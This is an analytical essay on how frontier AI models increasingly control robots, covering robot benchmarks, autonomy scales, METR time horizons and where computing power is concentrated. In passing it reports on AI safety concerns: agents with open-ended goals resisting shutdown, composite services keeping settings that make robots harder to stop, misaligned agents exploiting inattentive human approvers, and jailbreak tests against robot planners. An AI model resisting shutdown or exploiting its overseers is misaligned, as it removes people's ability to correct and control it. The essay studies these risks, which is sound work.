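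Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation attempt. But household chores remain hard, as they were in February. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry attempt ended with any items in the washing machine.

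Results on real robots were similar. The robotics company XDOF runs a test of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. OpenAI's earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 19.6%. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra Deals Embodied Models Another Critical Hit* (2026). The newer version tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

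### How closely robotics follows frontier models

Before these results, Michael argued that progress in robotics was only weakly tied to progress in frontier models. Robot developers did copy the language-model practice of training on as much data as possible, and they built small, freely available vision-language models into their systems. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, used a model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. But once such a model can reliably identify a cup and a sink, a more capable one doesn't necessarily help the robot control its fingers. Michael thought this explained why new frontier models seemed to make little difference to robotics.

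Tests that Anthropic published in July mostly fitted this view. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave language models control of several robot bodies. When the models had to move an arm directly, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks, and none got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The models were also far too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands.

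The same models did much better when they could instruct and overrule a vision-language-action (VLA) model. On familiar tasks, every combination still did worse than the VLA model alone. Combining them helped on three new tasks that the VLA model always failed, where Claude Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

Michael also saw several ways in which a future frontier model could suddenly overtake ordinary robotics research:

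- It could control robots itself. Michael expected that it would first make the high-level decisions and leave moment-to-moment movement to smaller models.
- It could build much more realistic simulations. Friction and delicate contact are hard to simulate, so developers still need data from real machines.
- It could make existing video useful for training, by inferring the movements and forces that a video doesn't record.
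- It could invent better training methods or an entirely different approach to robotics.

If one of these worked well enough, robots could improve quickly without long data-collection campaigns. A forecast that assumed robotics would continue to depend on such campaigns would underestimate the pace of progress.

Michael did not treat this as inevitable. Training advanced robots might take more real-world data than anyone has, and some of that data might only be available through slow, tedious remote operation. Coding agents were already very good by August but hadn't dramatically sped up robotics, which was some evidence for this. Ordinary robot models might also reach human level first, in which case help from frontier models would hardly matter.

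OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra, released 17 days after the essay appeared, made a clear difference to robotics. Unlike earlier general models, it could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that Astra completed 22.5% of attempts on the simulated part of RoboDojo, a standard set of robot tests, and ranked ahead of 40 dedicated robot models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% in the same comparison. By October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) listed five technical reports on Astra as a robot controller.

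Astra still had obvious weaknesses. It succeeded only 4% of the time on RoboDojo's precision tasks, half as often as a dedicated model that ranked seventh overall. Williams reports that it paused for seconds between movements and was far too large to run on a robot. It was also expensive to use. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) reports that controlling the robot directly took about 23 million tokens (the small pieces of data that a language model processes) per attempt. Combining Astra with π0.5, a newer version of Physical Intelligence's model, took about 12 million and succeeded 48% of the time on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The team found that Astra was better at choosing what to do than at controlling the robot reliably, which is close to the division of labour that Michael predicted.

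Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from an evaluation company, describes an index that tracks the odds that the leading robot controller will outscore π0 on the same test. For two years these odds doubled about every five months, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. By late November, general models held the top two places in the index. On the hardest tasks with real robots, however, the best language model fully finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use.

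The November results therefore partly weaken the first half of Michael's argument. The dedicated robot models in Playground's index are still improving at roughly the old pace even though frontier models have sped up, as one would expect if the robot models' progress depended mainly on their own data. But frontier models can now control robots themselves, and they do it well by the standards of the tests. Michael's description still fits the small models inside most modern robots, but no longer fits robotics as a whole.

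It is less clear how much of this came from general intelligence. Across 21 language models, those that are better at coding also tend to be better at controlling robots, as expected, since they control robots by writing code. But the newest leading models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict, and Playground suggests that laboratories may have begun training them specifically for it. If so, robot control is not simply a by-product of general intelligence, and a developer could choose to leave that training out. Either way, a country that buys or borrows these models could see its robots become more general because a foreign laboratory released an update, without any change in its national strategy.

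The evidence is best for direct control and for combining a frontier model with a smaller robot model. None of it amounts to the full leapfrog yet. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulations and training data, but that is still mostly a forecast. The tests also connect models to robots in very different ways, and Berman and colleagues found that the method of connection matters as much as the choice of model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% score on a simulated humanoid does not mean it could do 61% of the jobs in a house or factory.

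### What "task-specific" still means

The term "task-specific" describes everything a welding arm's software can do, but for a newer robot it may describe only the job the owner has assigned. The robot that tests batteries may have been built around a model that has also learned to recognise kitchen equipment, follow instructions and handle objects it will never encounter in the factory. Its hands and extra training still suit it to one job, but changing that job may take some new data and a few hours instead of the engineering project it once required. Parada reports that the on-device version of Gemini Robotics 2 can usually adapt to a completely new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

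A model can be general without being especially dangerous. The small vision-language models inside π0 and Helix encode some knowledge of many household objects, but they are far less capable than a frontier model and would be little help to anyone designing a virus. The argument that robots of this kind pose little catastrophic risk therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that their models are not very intelligent, rather than on the claim that they are narrow. That may be enough for now, but it depends on developers continuing to find small models sufficient.

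The weaker claim fails when a frontier model does the planning from a data centre. The robot may still only load brackets at a car factory, but the model instructing it can also write software and explain chemistry. Connecting the two gives the model a way to act on the physical world, though it doesn't make the model more knowledgeable. According to *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot with an internet connection.

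A more capable planner may also be safer in some respects. Google DeepMind tested its models against jailbreaks aimed at robots, using hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. ifeng Tech reported that DeepMind's general frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, while the specialised planner in Gemini Robotics 2 resisted 82%. A government that required the specialised model would have had the one that was easier to trick in this test.

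## Whether limiting the task limits the autonomy

A robot whose model knows far more than its job requires could still be safe if people can restrict what it does with that knowledge. Much of the theory behind this hope comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler thought people could have the abilities of very advanced AI without building a single agent with a goal for the future of the world, which is what studies at the time typically pictured. Such an agent would have reasons to avoid being shut down, gather resources and make itself smarter, because these help with almost any long-term goal.

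### Bounded services

The alternative is a collection of AI services, each of which performs a task with a definite end. Drexler's main example is translation, where the task ends when the system produces the translated text. A translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, using computation on anything except the text would serve no purpose. High intelligence alone therefore doesn't produce long-term plans.

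A collection of AI services gains general ability by including enough services, among them ones that develop new services. When someone needs a task done that no existing system can do, AI tools help interpret the request, suggest designs, build a system, test it and monitor it in use. The collection would gradually approach *comprehensive AI services*, able to do nearly anything people ask. AI research could still become very fast, because AI can take over most of the steps, but no single system would need to rewrite itself.

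This separation of development from use suits robots well. Developers of self-driving cars can pool data from a whole fleet, train a new version centrally and test it before any car receives it. The battery-testing humanoid in China's official template also comes close to a bounded service, because each operation is short and has a clear measure of success, and the robot has no goal left to pursue afterwards.

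A machine can work in a single industry without having a bounded task. An instruction to plug in a connector is finished once the connector is in, but an instruction to keep a power grid running has no end, and an AI agent following it would have some reason to prevent its own shutdown. Japan's plans for agentic AI in manufacturing and infrastructure could lead to both kinds of instruction. By Drexler's reasoning, a ministry that wants safe machines should care much more about how long a goal lasts and how much of the world it covers than about the sector.

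### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) locates the danger in systems that combine high levels of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (skill at mental work). Aguirre defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three. Such a system could replace people outright, and Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building it. Companies would instead build *tool AI*, which can be very capable but lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control.

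*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in the essay Keep The Future Human, gives examples of the least worrying systems. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at Go. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that they are harmless.

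Where a tool does act alone, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee should include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical engineering. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut them down. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, so the guarantee is still a research goal.

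Neither author wrote about welding arms or household humanoids in these terms, but the definitions are clear enough to place four systems roughly.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Very low: it runs unattended but makes no choices | Very low: one joint on one car frame | Very low |
| Delivery robot | High within its area: it finds a path and avoids people | Low: it carries goods from place to place | Low to moderate: mostly perception and navigation |
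| Household humanoid | Moderate: it acts alone on some chores and fails at many | Moderate and rising: many chores, in unfamiliar homes | Depends on the planner: modest with a small model, high with a frontier model |
| Frontier software agent | High, if its user permits it | Very high: most kinds of work on a computer | High: at or above expert level in some fields |

The welding arm and the delivery robot are clearly tools. A country that funded only machines like these would stay well away from Aguirre's danger zone. The frontier software agent is the closest to it.

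The household humanoid is hard to classify because its maker can change its capabilities overnight. Replacing a small planner with a frontier model makes the robot more intelligent and somewhat more general, even with the same motors and hands. Makers of humanoids want both changes, and if they succeed, autonomy is the only property left to restrict.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Customers may not want limits on an AI's autonomy. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a business that uses agents should outcompete one that uses tools, which only make suggestions, because an agent saves its user the time of reading and approving each one. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations can learn more efficiently.

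The economic half of this argument seems stronger for robots than for software. Japan wants robots because it is short of workers, and a robot that needs its own human supervisor saves no labour. A humanoid's motor controller also works far too fast for a person to approve each movement.

Drexler gives a partial answer by distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. In markets and on battlefields, fast reactions are so valuable that people may give machines tactical control despite the risks. There is less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because they have higher stakes, are less urgent, and leave people time to evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. Most of a robot's decisions are tactical by this standard. The manager of a thousand delivery robots can let them choose their own paths and still decide which districts they serve.

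That answer is more convincing for loss of control than for the gradual loss of human influence. Even without time pressure, a manager who finds that the AI's advice about districts is nearly always right will eventually stop checking it, because checking costs money.

In comments on Drexler's report, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection, that combined services may behave like an agent. Suppose a warehouse company uses one service to forecast demand, another to order stock and a third to direct the robots, while a fourth keeps whichever combination of settings earned the most last month. Each task is bounded, but the system as a whole pursues profit month after month. The fourth service might keep settings that make it harder for staff to stop the robots, simply because stoppages cost money.

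Drexler accepts that organisations can be drawn towards protecting themselves and gathering resources, and calls for more research on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. His main defence is that competing services don't add up to a single agent with a single goal. People can also control what information and resources each service receives, even if they can't understand the neural network inside it. Aguirre's composite tools rely on a similar idea, with people monitoring how the parts work together. This defence is weaker for a robot whose planner is a frontier model, because one part handles most of the reasoning.

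Drexler returned to the services model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and thought it still fitted reality quite well. People were mostly using language models for bounded jobs such as translating, summarising and writing code. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide these services, but a single general technology provided them all. This significantly weakened the argument that a general agent would be much harder to build than a set of services. Drexler now thought that people would probably build such agents, but still saw no persuasive case that they were more valuable or safer. He also found it far from reassuring that a language model can play the part of an agent with harmful goals when prompted.

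Events since then favour the revised view over the original one. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, though companies were spending heavily to increase it. Frontier agents now carry out long tasks by themselves. A government with a robotics strategy therefore can't count on the market to keep its machines from becoming agents. More autonomy won't be worthwhile in some jobs, but the government would need rules to limit it in the rest.

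### What autonomy scales measure

Rules on autonomy require a way to measure it, and researchers don't agree on one. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition even of the word "agent". They distinguish autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, from goal-directed behaviour, the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A machine can be highly autonomous with almost no goal-directed behaviour.

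Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known scale today is J3016, a standard for driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its designers built it for. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

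Waymo's driverless taxis, which are at Level 4, can cross a city with nobody at the wheel but can't accept a trip outside their service area. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) applies the same distinction between some conditions and all conditions to AI agents in general. Even a Level 5 car would go where its passenger told it to go, so a machine could reach the top of this scale without ever choosing a goal.

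*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designer has built it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names five levels after the user's role in each and illustrates them with an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The last column below applies the same roles to a warehouse robot.

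| Level and user's role | Research agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | A person steers by remote control; the robot steadies its grip |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work; the user can take over at any time | The robot does the easy picks and a remote operator does the rest |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | The robot plans its shift and asks which orders matter most |
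| 4. Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, help with blockages or consent to important steps | The robot works alone but asks before entering an area with people in it |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs or switch it off | The robot works alone; the supervisor has only an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes figures all day without supervision. Another agent may have more agency because it has dozens of tools, but less autonomy because it asks for its user's opinion before using them.

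Many robots working today resemble the calculator agent. A picking robot could work at level 5 for 20 hours a day, deciding for itself how to grasp each item, and still be unable to form goals about anything except picking. Limiting a robot's task therefore limits its agency but does little to limit its autonomy. This is fairly good news for catastrophic risk, because a machine that can't form new goals is unlikely to escape human control, even if people rarely supervise it.

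The comparison with a calculator fails when the robot contains a general planner, because a new instruction or a successful jailbreak can then replace the robot's assigned task. The planner can interpret the new goal, and the robot's arms and legs are useful for many other purposes.

Human approval is an obvious but imperfect safeguard for robots of this kind. Feng and colleagues warn that users who approve many requests may stop reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit their inattention. They also point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

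They propose an *autonomy certificate*. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. A household humanoid would need a new test when its planner was updated, even if the update came from a foreign laboratory. This would close a gap, though testers might struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

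### How software agents compare

An autonomy level describes who makes the decisions, but not how difficult the work is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty with a *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is the length of task that a model should complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

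P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and harder to measure. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

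Horizons below 16 hours are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The same proportional increase in horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

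Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. Even allowing for these limits, software agents are much closer than any current robot to combining Aguirre's three properties.

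A model's time horizon is not comparable to the number of hours a robot can work alone, because a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR also says that solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row still counts as a one-hour task. By that rule, a robot that picks items for 20 hours is repeating a task of a few seconds thousands of times.

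A 16-hour horizon in software also does not mean that a model could direct a robot through 16 hours of skilled manual work. How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a robot. A person can put a dish in a rack in seconds, but frontier models controlling a simulated humanoid nearly always failed at this. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

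The 50% success rate is another obstacle. A programmer can often discard a failed attempt and run the agent again, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. China's template for battery testing requires success at least 99% of the time. As an illustration, if β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of 4 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of less than 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

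The time horizon is more relevant to a robot that uses a frontier model as its planner. Deciding which machine to repair first, rewriting control code and ordering parts are closer to the work METR tests than moving a gripper is. The robot's hands might fail within seconds even though its planner could complete a project that would take a person many hours. Restricting such a robot to loading brackets would do little to contain the planner unless somebody also restricted the tools, accounts and networks the planner could reach.

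## Where the computing power sits

When a frontier model plans a robot's actions, it usually runs in a data centre controlled by someone other than the robot's owner. This matters for the second premise of the reassuring argument, that robots need little concentrated computing power.

AI uses computing power for training, for inference in data centres, and for inference on chips inside machines. The general-model strategy depends on the first two. OpenAI, for example, split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between research and training and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A pure product-embedded strategy would depend mainly on chips inside machines, after a modest amount of training. Actual robotics strategies need more computing power in data centres, because robots with remote planners use a data centre whenever they work,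 and a country that wants its own broad robot model, as Japan does with Noetra, needs somewhere to train it.

### How much computing goes into training

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that developers had tested on real robots handling objects. It then fitted one trend line to the largest of these and another to the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025, the training compute on the robot trend line was about 1% of that on the other.

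Individual models can be much further apart. The language model Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took about 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The ratio is

(5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>) / (6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>) ≈ 8,200

so π0.5 used about 8,000 times less.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times more Grok 4 used |
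|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted to control robots | Nvidia, adapted by Meta | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 360 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 860 |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4,500 |
| Helix | Figure AI | 8.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5,700 |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,200 |

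The largest robot model here used only about 0.3% of Grok 4's compute. The 1% figure is higher because it compares trend lines, and Grok 4 was above its line while the robot models of 2025 were below theirs.

These totals include the training of the general model that a robot developer started from, because Epoch AI counts all the training behind any part of a model that affects the robot's actions. The total for Google's RT-2 therefore includes the vision-language model underneath it and two older models that Google had used to build that one. Training on robot data is usually a small part of the total. The largest amount that Epoch AI found was about 10<sup>23</sup> operations for GR00T-N1.5, roughly a sixth of that model's total.

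The totals leave out the compute that developers use to generate artificial training data, which can be considerable. Nvidia's Cosmos models supplied data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. Training the largest Cosmos model took about 20 times as much compute as training GR00T-N1.

PaLM-SayCan, an older system in the data, is a better guide to the newest robots than π0.5 is. In 2022, Google researchers used PaLM, then one of the world's largest language models, to choose a robot's actions. Epoch AI's counting rule gives the whole system the same training compute as PaLM, so there was no gap between that robot and the frontier. The same would be true today of a robot controlled directly by GPT-6.2 Astra. The factor of 8,000 applies only to robots that run their own small models.

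Comparable estimates for the robot models of 2026 are hard to find. Epoch AI left out even the first Gemini Robotics, because nobody outside Google could work out its compute to within a factor of about 30. Newer models have probably used more. Generalist's second model reached 99% success on tasks the company chose, and the company attributes the improvement partly to more data and compute. It also trained about 99% of the model's parameters from scratch instead of starting from an existing vision-language model, so nearly all the model's training compute went into learning physical work (Generalist, 2026).

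Robot developers don't seem to be short of chips. Several of the best robot models come from companies that also train far larger language models, and Epoch AI infers that these companies would use more compute on robots if it helped. Scarce data and unreliable hardware are more likely obstacles. If somebody overcame them, the companies with the biggest data centres could quickly train much larger robot models. So the second premise is currently true of training, but largely because of a data shortage that the Chinese and Japanese governments are paying to end.

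### On the robot or somewhere else

*Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that most leading robot models have between 5 billion and 14 billion parameters, while leading language models have trillions. A robot developer has to begin with the hardware the robot can carry, whereas a language model developer can train the model first and then work out how to run it.

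One reason is speed, since a robot that reacts late may reach for a box that has moved. Another is cost, because the manufacturer must buy a chip for every robot it sells, whereas chatbot users supply their own devices and share the chips that run the chatbot.

The best chips draw too much power for a humanoid robot. Its battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot normally draws a few hundred watts. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips each draw 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. One would empty the battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot stood still. Humanoid makers therefore use chips such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which draws 40 to 130 watts and has about a tenth of the computing power of a Blackwell B200.

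Figure AI runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs the newer π0.7 on a single data-centre chip outside it. Nvidia's DreamZero predicts a short video of what is about to happen and works out the robot's movements from that. It needs two large chips to make about seven predictions a second, and on a Jetson Thor it would make less than one.

Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots could share one large chip, an Nvidia B300. They ran the DreamZero model, which produces the next 1.6 seconds of movement with each request, so a robot stalls if its next instructions take longer than that to arrive. With seven robots, 99% of the replies came within 1.16 seconds and none came too late. But they had simplified the model to make it faster, and didn't check whether robots would still do their jobs equally well.

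They also assumed that a signal takes only 10 milliseconds to travel to the chip and back, so the chip must be near the robots. A factory with 56 robots could therefore do its remote computing on a single eight-chip server in a back room, rather than in a giant data centre. Sharing chips may also save scarce materials. Compared with giving each robot its own chip, it takes a smaller amount of advanced silicon per robot once about seven robots share one, and less memory once about five do.

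A network can fail, and a mine or farm may not have one, so even a robot with a remote planner has to be able to stop safely by itself. Chiam and colleagues expect most large developers to settle on a mix of remote and on-board computing.

The more general a robot's job is, the more of its planning moves to the data centre. A robot that does one repetitive job needs little planning, and its whole model can fit on board. A robot that has to handle any request in any home needs a large planner. The first two premises are therefore connected, because a government that pays for more general robots also makes them more dependent on concentrated computing, even if every robot still has its own chip.

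### Ten million robots against one data centre

Suppose that each of the 10 million robots Japan wants by 2040 carried a Jetson Thor. Epoch AI measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many simple 8-bit operations a second. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors count as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. A Thor has roughly a tenth of that, so the fleet's total would be

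10,000,000 × 0.25 = 2.5 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, had computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s in late November. Together, the robots would have about 1.7 times as much.

This comparison overstates the robots' computing power relative to that of data centres, because many of Japan's 10 million robots would be simple machines with much cheaper chips. Data centres will also have grown by the time such a fleet exists. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

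The fleet would also be very bad at training a large model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 16 robots to hold one copy, and training needs several times more memory than that. The robots would then have to combine what each had learned, thousands of times. xAI's *Our gigafactory*, a description of the first Colossus data centre, reports that each server has a network connection of 2.8 terabits a second. That connection could send 2 terabytes in about six seconds, while a wireless link of 100 megabits a second would take nearly two days.

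Researchers have found ways to train with fewer exchanges, so a fleet might be able to train a smaller model, especially if the robots worked on it while charging overnight. But anyone who could afford 10 million robots could far more easily rent a data centre. The fleet's chips are well suited to their intended use, which is running 10 million copies of a small model at the same time.

### Who owns the chips

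Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power they rent abroad. Smugglers may bring in tens of thousands of chips a year or more, but closing the gap would take millions.

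Companies that use AI chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that was formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2, but its direct competitor Anthropic also uses it. Frontier laboratories don't yet dominate demand, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

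China's position looks no better site by site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has 18 times as many. Domestic chips are unlikely to make up the difference soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

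Chinese robotics depends on Nvidia too, though in a different way. MERICS finds that most of China's major humanoid companies use its products. UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first to receive the Jetson Thor. Unitree teaches its robots complicated movements in Nvidia's simulation software, and Galbot used another Nvidia program to create examples of robot hands grasping objects. Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker XPeng are working on alternatives.

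American export controls have so far focused on chips for data centres. Jetson chips compute quickly, but they have relatively low memory bandwidth and can't link to other chips, so they are of little use for training large models. MERICS warns that Washington could restrict them as they become more powerful. For now, the controls hold back Chinese general models much more than Chinese robots.

If the United States cut off China's supply of Jetson chips, Chinese robot makers might cope better than Chinese language model developers have. Nvidia made the previous Jetson generation with an older Samsung manufacturing process, and Huawei's chips already use comparable or finer processes. Replacing Nvidia's simulators and development tools could take longer than replacing the chip.

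Chips for robots and data centres also come from the same factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the Jetson Thor with the same process as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which earn Nvidia a higher profit margin. A million robot chips would need only about 10,000 silicon wafers, so robot makers aren't taking much capacity from other buyers yet. That would change if they wanted tens of millions of chips a year, which a country with Japan's ambitions might eventually need.

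### Concentration makes AI more dangerous and easier to watch

Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The company could also move chips from serving customers to research if its managers saw an opportunity. More computing power allows faster AI research, so concentrating it could lead to a sudden advance. The same chips can run huge numbers of AI agents, which would give whoever commanded them something like a large workforce that never refuses an order. Three or four chief executives could decide how to use that workforce, or a government could take it over.

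Spreading chips across millions of robots avoids some of this, because nobody can easily redirect the chips in warehouse robots towards designing the next frontier model. But control of the robots can still be concentrated. If one manufacturer can update the software in every robot it has sold, its managers have a kind of central power that wouldn't show up in a count of data centres.

Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps considerably in regulating AI. Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, tracks 99 of them using satellite images, building permits and company documents. At Colossus 2, its researchers counted 121 cooling units to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A government could do better by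 sending inspectors. If countries agreed to pause the largest training runs, they would check these buildings.

Training a robot model takes far fewer chips, so there is much less to see. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 64 of them could do all the training behind π0.5 in four weeks, including the general model it started from. They would fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary office building. Training Grok 4 would have taken 200,000 of the same chips about ten weeks.

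Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, however, and one site may serve several companies and hold many unrelated projects. To learn whether a company was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, a regulator would need records from inside the building or staff willing to talk. Sites that draw less than about 100 megawatts are also easy to miss, and estimates go out of date quickly. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on 6 November and 1,246 megawatts by the end of the month.

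Concentrating computing power probably raises the risk more than it lowers it as long as nobody uses the opportunity to inspect, because the danger comes with the chips while the safety benefit depends on governments building an inspection system. A strategy of embedding AI in products avoids much of the danger but also loses much of the opportunity for inspection, at least as long as its robots can manage without frontier planners.

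### Whether small robot models should escape the rules

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains. For π0.5,

10<sup>25</sup> / (6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>) ≈ 160

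so it falls below the line by a factor of about 160. The largest robot model in the table above is about seven times too small.

This exemption is sensible for many dangers. Regulators use compute because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests of general ability. Training π0.5 took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Training methods have improved since then, but a model trained with that much compute is still very unlikely to help anyone design a virus or to escape its owner's control. A threshold low enough to include π0.5 would also cover a lot of harmless software. By May 2025, at least 324 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and π0.5 used fewer than any of them.

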